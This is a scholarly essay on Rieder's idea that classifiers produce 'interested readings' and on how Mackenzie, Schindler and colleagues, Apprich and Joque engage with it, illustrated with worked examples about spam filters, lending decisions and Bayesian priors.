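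The goal also affects how accurate a reading has to be. Rieder suggests that in many commercial areas a success rate of 51% would be enough, because an advertiser only has to do better than random placement. He admits that this is a slight exaggeration and that other uses require higher accuracy.

People also classify for a purpose, and did so long before computers. Rieder quotes the librarian Jesse Shera, who wrote in 1952 that the classification of knowledge would consist of many schemes, "each constructed for a specific purpose". A loan officer with a paper form has the same goal as the lender Wonga. Interest alone therefore can't be what is new about the classifier.

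The better reply is that training changes how the purpose enters the decision. The loan officer must decide beforehand what to ask, and usually has some idea why the answer matters. A classifier weighs whatever the lender has recorded, including details nobody would have thought relevant. Rieder adds that online platforms gather labels from people's ordinary use of the service and can act on the results at once, for example by setting a price for each visitor. Both advantages are important, but they owe as much to the platform as to Bayes's theorem, and Maron's program had neither.

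The method also shapes the reading in ways that don't depend on the goal. A filter that only counts single words cannot distinguish "free, not urgent" from "urgent, not free", whether it is used to find spam or urgent mail. The independence assumption also causes the same error under either goal. In the spam example, a word that duplicated "invoice" made a message look less like spam than it should have. With the new labels, the same duplicate raises the odds that the message is urgent from 1.333 to 5.33.

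So other decisions matter besides the choice of target variable. If a lender records people's phones but not their rent payments, no choice of target will let a good record as a tenant count directly in an applicant's favour. Rieder's statements vary on this point. In the book, he calls the desired outcome the central place for values, but also says that designers make normative commitments at every step. In the Vienna lecture, he names three places: the data, the target variable and the labelling. The lecture's version is more accurate, and it leaves the rest of his argument intact.

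Rieder makes his strongest claim when he writes that "we know based on the decision we want to make", and that the distinction between "is" and "ought" disappears in a description made in order to prescribe. (He credits the distinction to Francis Bacon, but it is usually attributed to David Hume, who complained that moral writers pass from what is to what ought to be without explaining how.) If this means that people learn only what suits them, it is false, since lenders also learn of defaults they did not expect. It is more plausible as a claim about which questions people ask. A lender, for example, estimates the probability of default because it has to decide about loans.

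The distinction holds even then. In the iPhone example, an applicant without an iPhone had a 13.5% probability of default. Suppose one lender gains £20 on a repaid loan and loses £100 on a default. It should lend whenever the probability of default is below 20/120, or 16.7%, so it accepts this applicant. Another lender gains only £10 and loses the same £100, so its limit is 10/110, or 9.1%, and it refuses. Both can use the same classifier and agree about the facts. But even if profit is the only standard, what each lender should do also depends on its gains and losses, which the classifier did not estimate.

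In Rieder's defence, an automatic system can take this last step without anyone looking at the probability, and the applicant sees only the refusal. The lender also has little reason to find out anything that would not change its decisions. Its classifier can show that people without iPhones default more often, but not whether those who defaulted had lost their jobs, fallen ill or borrowed at a rate they could not afford.

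## What have other scholars made of the argument?

Beer's introduction to the special issue responds to Rieder's article directly, but only on a few points. Ryan Shaw reviewed Rieder's book in 2021 for the *Journal of the Association for Information Science and Technology*, a leading journal in the field whose early history the book tells. Other scholars have worked on the same questions without citing Rieder. They include Schindler, Klumbytė and Fuller (2025), who edited a 2025 special issue of *Computational Culture* on Bayesian methods, in *Situated Bayes*, and the media theorist Clemens Apprich (2025), in *Learning How to Learn*. Where they agree with Rieder, they reached their conclusions independently, though all of them draw on Adrian Mackenzie's book *Machine Learners* (2017).

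### Mackenzie and the labels

Mackenzie studies machine learning as a practice, with close attention to its mathematics. Schindler and colleagues call his book a "crucial inspiration" for thinking with formulas such as Bayes's theorem. Rieder uses it more narrowly, as an account of how researchers observe a classifier at work. These researchers follow a stream of measures such as error rates and draw scatterplots, heatmaps, tree diagrams and many other kinds of picture.

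Rieder disagrees with Mackenzie in a footnote. He writes that Mackenzie goes deep into the mathematics but is "remarkably silent" about where training data come from, how people label them, and how online platforms make both part of their ordinary operation.

Measures of a filter's accuracy depend on the labels. Precision, for example, is the share of the messages a filter marks as spam that really are spam. If a filter marks 40 messages and the mail company's staff have labelled 36 of them as spam, its precision is 90%. But if 12 of the 36 are newsletters that the user signed up for and wants to read, its precision by the user's labels is 24/40, or 60%. The filter and its mathematics are the same in both cases. Someone who judges the filter only by error rates calculated from the company's labels accepts the company's definition of an error.

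Rieder's book also extends the idea of an interested reading to website testing. Google offered developers a service, built on Bayesian statistics, that showed different versions of a page to random samples of users and found which best achieved a chosen goal. If 30 of 1,000 visitors subscribe after seeing one version and 45 of 1,000 after seeing another, the developer will probably keep the second. The visitors have labelled the two designs just by using the site. They had no say in choosing the goal, and the test does not record whether they later regretted subscribing.

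Rieder criticises Mackenzie for what he leaves out, which gives no reason to doubt Mackenzie's account of the mathematics. One needs the mathematics to explain, for instance, why a naive Bayes classifier is overconfident when words overlap. Mackenzie continues this mathematical approach in his article for Schindler and colleagues' 2025 issue, which they summarise as an attempt to understand Bayesian methods by working with sampling procedures and approximations.

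### A "non-interested" method

Schindler and colleagues write that Bayes's method is aimed at being "non-interested", a term they take from the philosopher Isabelle Stengers. They mean that the method is abstract, so people can apply it to different problems without committing themselves to a particular picture of the world. Rieder holds much the same view of the technique, although his phrase "interested reading" seems to contradict theirs. He thinks the interest comes from the categories and labels, so a spam filter can use a non-interested theorem to produce an interested reading of the mail.

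The two works also have different subjects. Schindler and colleagues discuss Bayesian inference, in which a person revises a prior belief as data arrive, whereas most of what a spam filter does depends on its labels.

Schindler and fellow editors want to connect Bayesian inference with what the feminist scholar Donna Haraway calls *situated knowledge*. Haraway's idea is that people always know things from some position, and that those who claim to have no position are usually presenting their own as universal. A Bayesian has to state a prior, so the editors suggest that priors could make part of a person's standpoint visible. They point to existing methods for helping experts express their knowledge as probabilities, and propose that anyone whose position gives them special insight into the matter should count as an expert.

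Suppose a lender wants to know how often a new group of borrowers will default. Its analyst starts from a prior equivalent to 2 defaults among 20 imaginary borrowers. A debt adviser who has worked with the group for years starts from 1 default among 50. Of the first 100 real borrowers, 12 default. The analyst's estimate is now 14/120, or 11.7%, and the adviser's is 13/150, or 8.7%. If the lender refuses anyone with a risk above 10%, whether the group can get credit depends on whose prior the lender uses. Both priors are explicit, so people can argue about them.

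But priors matter less as evidence accumulates. After 10,000 loans and 1,200 defaults, both estimates are about 12%. More data does not reduce the effect of how the lender defines a default. If it counts every payment that is a day late as a default, it will still do so after 10,000 loans, and the adviser cannot challenge that definition by choosing a different prior. For a company with a lot of data, Rieder's question about the target variable therefore matters more than the editors' question about the prior.

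### What an explicit prior reveals

Schindler and colleagues illustrate their proposal with the vocabulary of their own special issue. They took the ten most frequent words in the other nine articles, leaving out very common words such as "the", and tried to predict from a word's total number of occurrences how many articles it appears in. The ordinary method, least squares, finds the straight line with the smallest total of squared errors:

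number of articles = 0.016 × occurrences + 4.206

The editors object that a single line like this looks more authoritative than it should, as if the writers had been obeying a law. In the Bayesian version, they gave prior distributions to the slope, the constant and the size of the errors, and a computer drew 16,000 combinations of values that were plausible given the priors and the data. They plotted 500 of the resulting lines together. Most rise, but they differ a good deal, so a reader can see how uncertain the relationship is.

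The average of the Bayesian lines, with a slope of 0.030 and a constant of 1.065, is also quite different from the first line, largely because of the prior for the constant. The editors explain that they knew only that the constant should be positive, since every word appears in at least one article. But the prior they chose, the right-hand half of a standard bell curve, is much more restrictive. It gives a probability of about 95% that the constant is below 2, and only about 3 in 100,000 that it is as high as the first line's 4.206. With only ten words as evidence, such a strong prior pulls the constant down.

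This supports the editors' argument, perhaps more strongly than they intended. They published their prior, so anyone can see what they assumed and try a different prior. Outsiders could not do this if a company published only its predictions.

The editors also made assumptions that are not in the prior. "Probability" occurs 331 times, in eight of the nine articles. The least-squares line predicts that it appears in 9.5 articles, and the average Bayesian line predicts 11. Both predictions exceed the total because the editors assumed a straight line, which has no upper limit, and drawing 500 straight lines does not correct this. The editors also chose what to predict, and they say openly that they chose it for illustration. They acknowledge part of the problem when they warn that many lines on a graph still share the graph's coordinates, and that some things do not readily map to numbers.

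The argument also has practical limits. Schindler and colleagues note that people in machine learning usually prefer "noninformative" priors, which are meant to influence the result as little as possible, or use a prior only to keep the numbers within a reasonable range. Such priors reveal little about anyone's standpoint. The editors also describe an article in their issue by Christopher Lawless on using Bayesian reasoning to weigh forensic evidence, including DNA. Prejudice and unspoken norms can affect how investigators apply the method even when its formal description is clear.

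### Hidden assumptions and open goals

Apprich comes closest to Rieder's argument. He rejects the idea that a model simply finds what is in the data, because people select the features, the type of model and the objective. The desired outcome, he writes, is "always already inscribed in the process". Both scholars cite a 2012 article by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos. Rieder objects to Domingos's comparison of machine learning to farming, "which lets nature do most of the work", and answers that farmers want to grow crops, not to understand the world. Apprich quotes Domingos with approval on the point that a learning program needs assumptions beyond its data.

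Apprich objects that these assumptions are hidden. He recommends *Bayesian belief networks*, diagrams in which arrows connect variables that depend on one another. In a medical network, arrows might connect a disease with its symptoms and risk factors, and doctors could inspect and correct the arrows. A naive Bayes classifier is a very simple network of this kind, with one arrow from the category to each feature.

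Apprich says the arrows show causes, which is too strong. If a lender records only whether its customers have iPhones and whether they default, an arrow from phones to defaults fits the records just as well as one from defaults to phones, and neither need cause the other. Whoever draws the network has to supply the causal knowledge. Apprich concedes, though, that causal relations may be too complex for these networks to capture.

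Making assumptions explicit would help with many of the faults that worry Apprich, but it would not answer Rieder's objection to goals that are already explicit. The payday lender openly aims to avoid defaults. If it published its whole network, applicants would better understand why it had refused them, but it would still have judged them by their value to the lender.

One of Apprich's examples shows why the goal needs separate attention. In 2018, the Austrian public employment service developed a program to classify job seekers and allocate support among them. Apprich argues that predicting poorer prospects for women from past data perpetuates the inequality that produced the data. Whether it does so depends partly on how the service uses the prediction. A woman with a low score will get less help if the service spends its money where it expects the quickest results, but more if it spends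 most on those who face the greatest obstacles. An explicit prior would not settle how the service ought to spend its money.

### Is the Bayesian part the political part?

Schindler and colleagues regard Justin Joque's *Revolutionary Mathematics* (2022), which is about statistics and capitalism, as a good reason to be suspicious of their own hopes for Bayes. As they describe it, Joque shows how useful Bayesian statistics is to companies that make money by collecting data about people and predicting what they will do. They connect this with the mathematician Émile Borel's 1924 proposal to measure a person's belief by how much they would bet on it. By this measure, someone who would pay up to £12 for a ticket worth £100 if a borrower defaults believes that the probability of default is 12%. *Chances Are*, an essay in the magazine Real Life on what it calls the Bayesian revolution, also ties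 knowledge to its "material value".

This is close to the accounting realism that Rieder takes from Desrosières, in which people judge a figure by its use in a practice. But Rieder's argument does not depend on the Bayesian view of probability as belief. A lender could replace Bayes's theorem with logistic regression, a standard method that finds a weight for each feature without any prior, and still read customers' profiles for signs of creditworthiness. So even if Bayesian statistics is especially capitalist in some way, that is not what makes the lender's reading interested.

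The Bayes classifier also fits badly into Real Life's history, in which Bayesian methods had to wait for modern computers because they require so much calculation. Many of them did have to wait, including the kind of simulation that Schindler and colleagues ran, but a naive Bayes classifier only counts and multiplies, and Maron had one working by 1961.

Joque's account is more helpful on what a prediction is for. In a passage that Apprich quotes, Joque contrasts older statistics, which looked for repeatable facts about populations, with Bayesian abstractions, which are made for each case and yield a thought that is "not universal, but merely momentary". The payday lender does want something like this, because it needs a figure for one applicant today and will not mind if the pattern behind the figure has disappeared in a year. But the contrast is less sharp for a naive Bayes classifier, which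 calculates that figure from the records of many past customers.

### Language models and human feedback

Apprich also considers language models. He describes transformers, the neural networks they are based on, as working out rules implicitly from a great deal of text. In a note, he adds that developers also use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. He considers this exchange essential to the model's success and concludes that it is inaccurate to say that machines learn by themselves. In Rieder's terms, the comparisons are labels. Apprich does not go into who chooses the people who make them or who writes their instructions, the kinds of questions Rieder accuses Mackenzie of neglecting.
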